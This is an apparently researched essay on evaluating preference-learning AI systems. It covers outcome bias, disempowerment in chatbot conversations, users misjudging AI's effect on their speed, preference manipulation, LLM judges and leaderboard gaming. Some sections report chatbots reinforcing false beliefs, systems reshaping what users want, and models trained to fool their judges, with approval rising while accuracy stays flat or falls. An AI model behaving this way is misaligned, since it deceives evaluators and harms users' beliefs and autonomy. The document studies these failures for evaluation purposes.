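One in five customers who follow the bad advice to buy C will be delighted, because their TV happens to play 3D films. They will rate the chatbot higher than the customers who bought B do, although the chatbot had no more basis for its claim in their case than in the others. Judging a decision by its result is called outcome bias. Knox and colleagues' regret model avoids this bias for clips, because it counts buying a lottery ticket as a bad decision even when the ticket wins.

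Averaging helps if the risks are ordinary. A single buyer of C does better than a single buyer of B 20% of the time. With five buyers of each, C's buyers have the higher average gain less than 1% of the time.

Rare disasters are harder to average out. Suppose a chatbot tells people to skip a $20 safety check on their heater, and one in 1,000 of them suffers $100,000 of damage as a result. The advice costs people $80 each on average. But if we ask 100 of them a year later, there is a 90% chance that none has had any damage, in which case all are glad to have saved the money. Their ratings would make reckless advice look good, and an expert who read the conversation on the first day would have judged it more accurately.

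A simulator can reduce the role of luck by drawing many possible outcomes for the same decision, whereas a real customer experiences only one. Somebody still has to assign realistic probabilities to the rare outcomes. The alternative is to judge a decision by what the adviser knew at the time, which separates skill from luck but requires a judge who understands the odds.

### Regret in real conversations

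People don't always come to regret bad advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of regret in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They studied what they call disempowerment, which happens when a person's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions go against their values.

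Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm that a user is the victim of a conspiracy, declare their partner toxic, or write every message they send to a romantic interest. The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out the irrelevant ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

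The most common severe form was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened. In about 0.048% of conversations, users adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they took actions they seemed to regret, such as sending a message the chatbot had drafted. One typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never return to the conversation to say so.

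To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, all three kinds | Above average |
| User had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| User had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own | Well below average |

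The last two rows are the closest the study comes to a later rating. Users who had noticed a bad result were unhappy, while users who had come to believe something false were still pleased. Most of the users with a false belief still expressed it, so asking them again later might not have changed their ratings unless something had changed their minds.

Nobody asked the same user twice, so the table can't show that individual ratings fell. People also choose which conversations to rate, and no one knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues add that high ratings could partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone, which a later rating wouldn't correct.

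### Misjudging one's own speed

In the shopping study, the researchers told people how their purchase had turned out. Users of real systems usually have to work this out for themselves. To judge how much a system helped, they also have to imagine how they would have done without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI tools.

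| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. They knew how long they had worked, because the measured effect is based on times they reported themselves after each task. But they misjudged how their speed with AI compared with their speed without it, even though the group had worked for hundreds of hours, some with AI and some without. Users have to make the same comparison to answer a question such as "How much time did this save you?"

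The speed result describes tools from the first half of 2025 and is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Models have improved since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

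Self-assessments may still be unreliable even if AI no longer slows people down. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The survey defined value by what the worker's team or managers would find valuable. Answers therefore depend heavily on whether the question is about speed or value, perhaps because AI lets people quickly do a lot of extra work that matters little. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Their estimates may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected.

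These studies concern productivity, and people may be better at judging whether they like a robot's driving or a chatbot's tone. Still, the studies are a reason to doubt users' estimates of a system's effect, including estimates made long after the interaction.

### When the system has changed the user

So far the user has learned more but has wanted the same thing. A system can also change what the user wants. Suppose a user can spend their evenings on quiet documentaries or angry political videos. At first they value an evening of documentaries at 5 and an evening of angry videos at 1. If a system shows them the angry videos for a year, they come to value an evening of those at 8.

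| Who judges the year | Documentaries | Angry videos |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | 5 | 1 |
| The person at the end | 5 | 8 |

If the later self judges, the system should show angry videos. If the earlier self judges, it shouldn't.

The same numbers could come from chess lessons instead of angry videos. A user who once found chess boring has come to love it, and most people would say that the later self is right. A rule that uses only the numbers therefore can't count the earlier self as right about the videos and the later self as right about chess.

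*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this problem using a reward function that can change, partly because of what the system does. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment for this setting. Each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Letting the later self judge gives the system a reason to turn people into whoever is easiest to please. Adding up how much the person values each evening at the time has the same problem, as long as the change comes early enough. Always letting the earlier self judge removes any reason to manipulate people, but it holds them to tastes they may have outgrown. In the example, requiring both selves to approve rules out the angry videos but also chess. One could instead ask what the person would have come to want without the system, but nobody can observe that, and friends,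 schools and advertising would have influenced them anyway.

Sharma and colleagues instead define a person's values as deeper principles that hold across many situations and that each person has to discover for themselves. A change in behaviour is then harmless if it fits those principles, whichever self approves of it. This definition seems to match what people object to in the case of the angry videos, but it makes measurement harder because the researchers could rarely observe anyone's values.

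A partial solution is to ask users whether they approve of the change itself. Somebody who signs up for chess lessons wants to become a person who enjoys chess. Few people would agree in advance to become angrier so that they watch more videos. If a user consents to the kind of change beforehand, and still approves afterward when they learn how the system brought it about, we have much better reason to trust their later rating. But people can't consent to changes they can't imagine, and a thoroughly manipulated person might approve of the manipulation too.

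### What waiting costs

When ratings are delayed, some users drop out, and rarely at random. Suppose a chatbot's advice helped 50 of 100 users and harmed the other 50. If 80% of those it helped answer a later survey but only 40% of those it harmed do, then 67% of the answers are positive. The bias can also go the other way, if people with complaints are more eager to answer. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks in which AI was forbidden. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most.

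Developers may also not have time to wait. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and invited them back after about a year. Such a study can reveal slow effects on well-being, but the developer may have replaced the model studied by the time the results arrive.

The most difficult problem is telling how much of a user's improvement the AI caused. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that challenges people's beliefs about their breakup. After seven days, users were less distressed than a control group that had only filled in questionnaires. After a month, the advantage seemed to persist but was smaller, and both groups had kept improving. Without the control group, users who felt better after a month might have credited the chatbot with improvement that would have happened anyway.

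Random assignment solves this, but people have to accept what they are assigned. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned some regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, surveyed them during and at the end of the break, and invited them to another survey two weeks later. This design can show how AI assistants affect people's social lives overall. Comparing two policies would require assigning people to one or the other and keeping them from using anything else, which is hard to enforce for long.

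As other events add up, the difference between two policies also becomes harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

If users' ratings of two chatbots differ by half a standard deviation just after the conversation, 63 people per group are enough to detect the difference. If only a tenth of a standard deviation is left after six months, each group needs about 1,570 people. If 40% of participants drop out by then, researchers have to recruit about 2,600 per group, and the result is reliable only if those who left resemble those who stayed.

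## What have benchmark designers proposed, and what does each proposal cost?

Few benchmark designers can follow thousands of people for six months, so they have looked for faster tests. Some measure regret more widely, by changing the environment or training a new policy on the learned reward. Others ask the system a few well-chosen questions, or have people or language models judge its behaviour.

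The strictest measure a benchmark can fairly use depends on the person the system learns from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues order measures from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the learned reward leads to good actions, while the strongest requires the learned reward function to match the person's own. If the person is still finding out what they like, and we know only that their average regret shrinks, no method can guarantee more than the weakest. If their choices instead settle into a Boltzmann-rational pattern, a method can approach the reward itself, up to a constant, just by counting the choices. A benchmark that scores reward recovery on the first kind of person would therefore penalize methods for failing to do something impossible.

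### More environments and new policies

Since low regret in one kitchen may not carry over to another, Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing in several, which is common practice elsewhere in machine learning. The number needed depends on how rare the failures are. If a robot fails in 5% of kitchens, there is a 36% chance that a test in 20 randomly chosen ones will find no failure. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure requires 59 kitchens.

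Fewer may be enough if the aim is only to rank learning methods. For the simulated car, the correlation between relative reward in training and in testing averaged 0.48, but the rank correlation averaged 0.76, so the order of the estimates carried over better than their sizes.

An adversarial search can find failures that random tests miss, but it doesn't show how often they would occur. For example, the robot might do badly only in a kitchen with the stove in the doorway, and nobody has a kitchen like that. Both kinds of test also need a true reward.

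McKinney and colleagues want more studies to train new policies on the frozen reward, as they did, because people may want to reuse it with a more powerful learning algorithm. In their experiment with the two-legged runner, they learned ten rewards per setting and trained five new policies on each, which added 50 training runs per setting. That much retraining is feasible for a simulated runner but not for a large language model. Accuracy tests such as *RewardBench 2* avoid this retraining, but Malik and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest score may not produce the best policy. Retraining could also lead evaluators to reject a method that serves its users well, if people will only ever use the original policy.

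### A driving test for values

An examiner can decide whether somebody drives safely without learning everything the driver wants. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, apply this idea to robots. They look for the shortest list of questions that separates robots whose behaviour suits a person from robots whose behaviour doesn't. A policy π suits the person if, in every state s,

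V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V\*(s) is the highest return the person could expect from that state, and V^π(s) is the policy's expected return, both under the person's reward. The test therefore limits regret, and a robot can pass with a reward function quite different from the person's.

The exact version, with ε = 0, assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot always does what is best under its own weights w′. For each state, the examiner takes one action that is best for the person and one that isn't, and works out the discounted features that would follow from each if the person's best policy took over afterwards. If d is the first list of features minus the second, the robot passes if

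w′·d > 0

for every such pair. Many of these conditions follow from others, and linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, can find and remove them. The ones left over make up the test. The inequality is strict because a robot that values everything equally would otherwise pass, though it might do anything.

The user values the three destinations, A, B and C, at 10, 6 and 0, so a robot that can always reach A must prefer A to B and A to C. Learned reward 1 passes this test and learned reward 2 fails. Now suppose the direct road to A is sometimes closed, and on some of those days a shuttle runs that ends at A or C with equal probability. The robot must then also prefer B to C, and B to the shuttle, which is worth 5 on average. Checking two preferences, A over B and B over the shuttle, is enough, because any robot with both must also value C least. Learned reward 1 now fails on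 the shuttle, and learned reward 2 still fails on A and B.

Brown and colleagues prove that an examiner can verify a robot's alignment exactly if they can ask for its weights, rewards, expected returns or preferences between courses of behaviour. An examiner who can only watch single actions can never be certain, because the robot may act differently next time. In random grids, a test that followed whole informative routes was still almost always right, while a shorter test passed more unsuitable robots.

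Their most surprising result is that an examiner who can build any environment, and see the robot's whole policy in it, needs only two environments to test the robot. Its behaviour in those two determines whether it suits the person in every environment with the same states and reward, even if the dynamics and the discount factor change. Nobody can build arbitrary environments for a physical robot, so this result is mostly of theoretical interest.

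When a person can't write down their reward, the test questions come from comparisons they have answered. In a driving simulation with simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons. In a small pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%.

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the robot and the human use the same features. If neither list of features includes chipped glasses, a robot can pass the test and still chip glasses. The test also assumes that the robot acts on its stated preferences, which is doubtful for a language model because it may answer a question one way and behave in another. A robot that guesses would pass a six-question test only once in 64 attempts on average, but a robot trained on those questions can pass every time, so the examiner would have to keep the questions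 secret or write new ones.

### Language models as judges

Rating by a panel of users requires none of these assumptions, but every new policy needs new ratings, and the Minecraft tournament took 273 hours of human work. Many researchers therefore ask a language model to score each answer or pick the better of two, and check a sample of its verdicts against people's. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an early study by Zheng found that strong judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

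Agreement can be even higher when the judge knows what to look for and the differences are obvious. Ma and colleagues gave a judge each user's requirements, and it preferred the same answer as human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But these were easy cases, because the annotators had scored the better answers 0.97 on average and the worse ones 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of annotators about personalised answers in 90% of cases.

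Judges do worse on other tasks. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a κ of 0.48 between a judge and the human majority, and 0.59 with a newer model, compared with 0.72 among the human experts. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers that contain advertising. With three options to choose from, their majority verdict matched the human label only about half the time. Judges often make the same errors, so adding more judges may not add independent opinions.

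Matching one user is a different task from matching a group. *Puda* (2026), a study of personalised AI, had eight people rate results on three criteria. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.33 to 0.47, while the average of all eight had a reliability of 0.80 to 0.88. The judge's scores correlated with that average at 0.45 to 0.53. Given those reliabilities, one more person's ratings should correlate with it at roughly 0.5 to 0.65, so the judge was slightly worse than an extra rater. Even a judge that matched the average perfectly would be little help to a user with unusual tastes.

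*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared an LLM judge's assessments with users' own ratings. 47 people rated episodes recommended to them, and the judge assessed the episodes using a profile of each person's listening. The judge identified 66% of the episodes that clashed strongly with the person's interests.

Language models can also play the user for a whole conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people who acted out the same 165 customer-service requests with the same AI agent. On an index of how closely they resembled real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, and people scored 92.7. Simulated users were too cooperative, which raised the agent's success rate. They also rated the agent too generously, with GPT-5.1 overrating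 its overall quality by 18% of the scale. The benchmark's coded reward, which checks whether the database ends up in the right state, had little relation to how good people found the service.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulation worked worst for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a benchmark that relies on it may misjudge how well an agent serves them.

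### When a system trains against its judge

These agreement rates can fall sharply once a system learns what the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026, not the Zhou of the customer-service study) trained language models on school maths problems, using each model's own verdicts as the reward. The judge saw each answer but not the correct solution. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers was about 20% both before and after training. A panel of three judges from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve each one.

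The models had to answer without reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so their low accuracy left room for a large gap. When a model could reason and got 84% right at the start, the gap after training was under nine percentage points. Zhou also found that making the judge commit to its own solution first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. It is hard to see how this would work for an essay, where the judge can't calculate in advance what the user would like.

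Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested 12 combinations of judge and policy on similar problems. Approval rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it, but none clearly gained accuracy. In the worst case, approval reached 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With the best judge, approval of the same policy rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. Wang also trained both policies on correct answers, which improved the larger one by about five percentage points but had no detectable effect on the smaller one, so the judges don't fully explain the lack of improvement.

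Training against a judge can also make benchmarks that use other judges unreliable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters against a judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to write answers that fool model judges, and in creative writing on Arena-Hard it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several of the leading models of 2025.

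A separate judge can still be useful. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), one judge supplied the reward and another measured how harmful the trained models' answers were. On 150 answers, the second judge agreed with three researchers almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect). Harmful answers may, however, be easier to recognise than subtle mistakes.

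### Public rankings under pressure

Public arenas collect votes from real users, but a high ranking is valuable enough that developers have a reason to game it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena and counted 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site before the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Developers could test many versions and publish only the best score.

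Part of the gain from testing many versions is luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, and estimates that testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a larger gain, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another.

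The size of the effect depends mostly on the number of votes. If 27 identical versions each have a 95% interval of ±20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to a 53% win rate against an equally good version. Four times as many votes would halve this overestimate, and scoring the chosen version only on new votes would remove it.

Fresh votes don't help if a developer has tuned a model to voters' tastes. The organisers said Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025), and they added the downloadable version separately. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said of the Llama 4 benchmarks that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

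Developers can also prepare for the arena by training on its data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show that users would vote differently.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to, say, three private versions at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows several private versions, but a score stays preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. A model scored before release must also be identical to the one the public receives. These rules address lucky scores and switched models, but a developer can still pick the version that flatters people most.

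People can also manipulate rankings. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using over 100,000 real votes on 55 models. Manipulating the votes, the prompts or the list of entries could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and combining these methods could lift one by up to 45. They propose defences against each method, but any Bradley-Terry ranking that lets anybody vote, write prompts or submit models is vulnerable. An invited panel is harder to manipulate, but it costs more and represents fewer kinds of user.

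### The proposals compared

Researchers could use a proxy reward for the tests that need a true reward, but they would then inherit its errors.

| Proposal | What must be known in advance | Detects failure in new environments? | Detects errors the user can't see? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several test environments | True reward and likely environments | Yes, if the tests include similar ones | Yes, if the true reward counts them | Finding the best policy in each environment |
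| Retraining | True reward | Only if the new policy is tested there | Yes, if the true reward counts them | Many training runs |
| Value alignment verification | The person's reward or preferences, and the features | Yes, within the family it covers | Only if the features include them | Strong assumptions about the robot |
| Invited panel of users | Nothing about the reward | Only where people try the system | No, unless somebody shows them | People's time |
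| Model judge | Human ratings to check it against | Only in the cases it judges | Only if it gets information users lack | New checks after each round of training |
| Public ranking | Nothing about the reward | Only for what visitors ask | No | Many votes and protection from gaming |

### A protocol for a household robot

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a robot that clears up after dinner is better than the old one. The robot learns from each household how fast to work, how carefully to handle the dishes and which leftovers to keep. The developer could report these results separately:

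- **Regret in simulation.** Researchers write 20 simulated users with known weights and run both versions in 60 random kitchens. An adversarial search adds 20 difficult ones. For ten of the users, the researchers also train five new policies on the learned reward.
- **First choice.** Each of 90 households watches both versions do the same four jobs, in random order and without knowing which is which. After each job, they say which version they prefer.
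- **Inspection.** An inspector checks every job for problems the household may have missed, such as chipped glasses, spoiled food or wear on the robot's arm.
- **Second choice.** The household reads the inspector's report and chooses again.

Detecting that 60% of decided answers favour one version takes about 190 decided answers. If each household gives four answers, and those answers have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises to 190·1.3, or 247. The 90 households give 360 answers, which leaves 252 decided answers if 30% are ties. The inspector sees 360 jobs per version. If none involves serious damage, the true rate is probably below 0.8%, though this is less certain if damage is concentrated in a few homes.

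A model could also judge the videos. If it agreed with 80% of the 252 decided answers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The developer could then use the model to screen small changes between panels, as long as the robot never trains on the model's verdicts.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The new version has lower regret, but households prefer the old one both times | The simulated users lack something real users care about | Ask households for their reasons |
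| Households prefer the new version at first and the old one after the inspection | The new version's damage is easy to miss | Which damage changed their minds |
| Households have no preference at first, but prefer the new version after the inspection | Its advantages are hard to see | Whether they still prefer it a month later |
| The new version does better in random kitchens but worse in adversarial ones | It has a rare failure | How common such kitchens are and how much harm it does |
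| The robot does well, but newly trained policies do badly | The policy is good but the reward isn't reliable | Whether anybody plans to reuse the reward |
| Some households strongly prefer each version | Tastes differ, or the robot learned some people's preferences better | Each household's results separately |

If each comparison takes 20 minutes, the panel needs 120 hours of people's time, not counting the inspections. The panel is large enough to detect a 60% preference, but detecting a 55% preference would take about 360 households. If the developer chose the new version because it did best of several with these households, the final comparison needs different households, just as an arena needs fresh votes.
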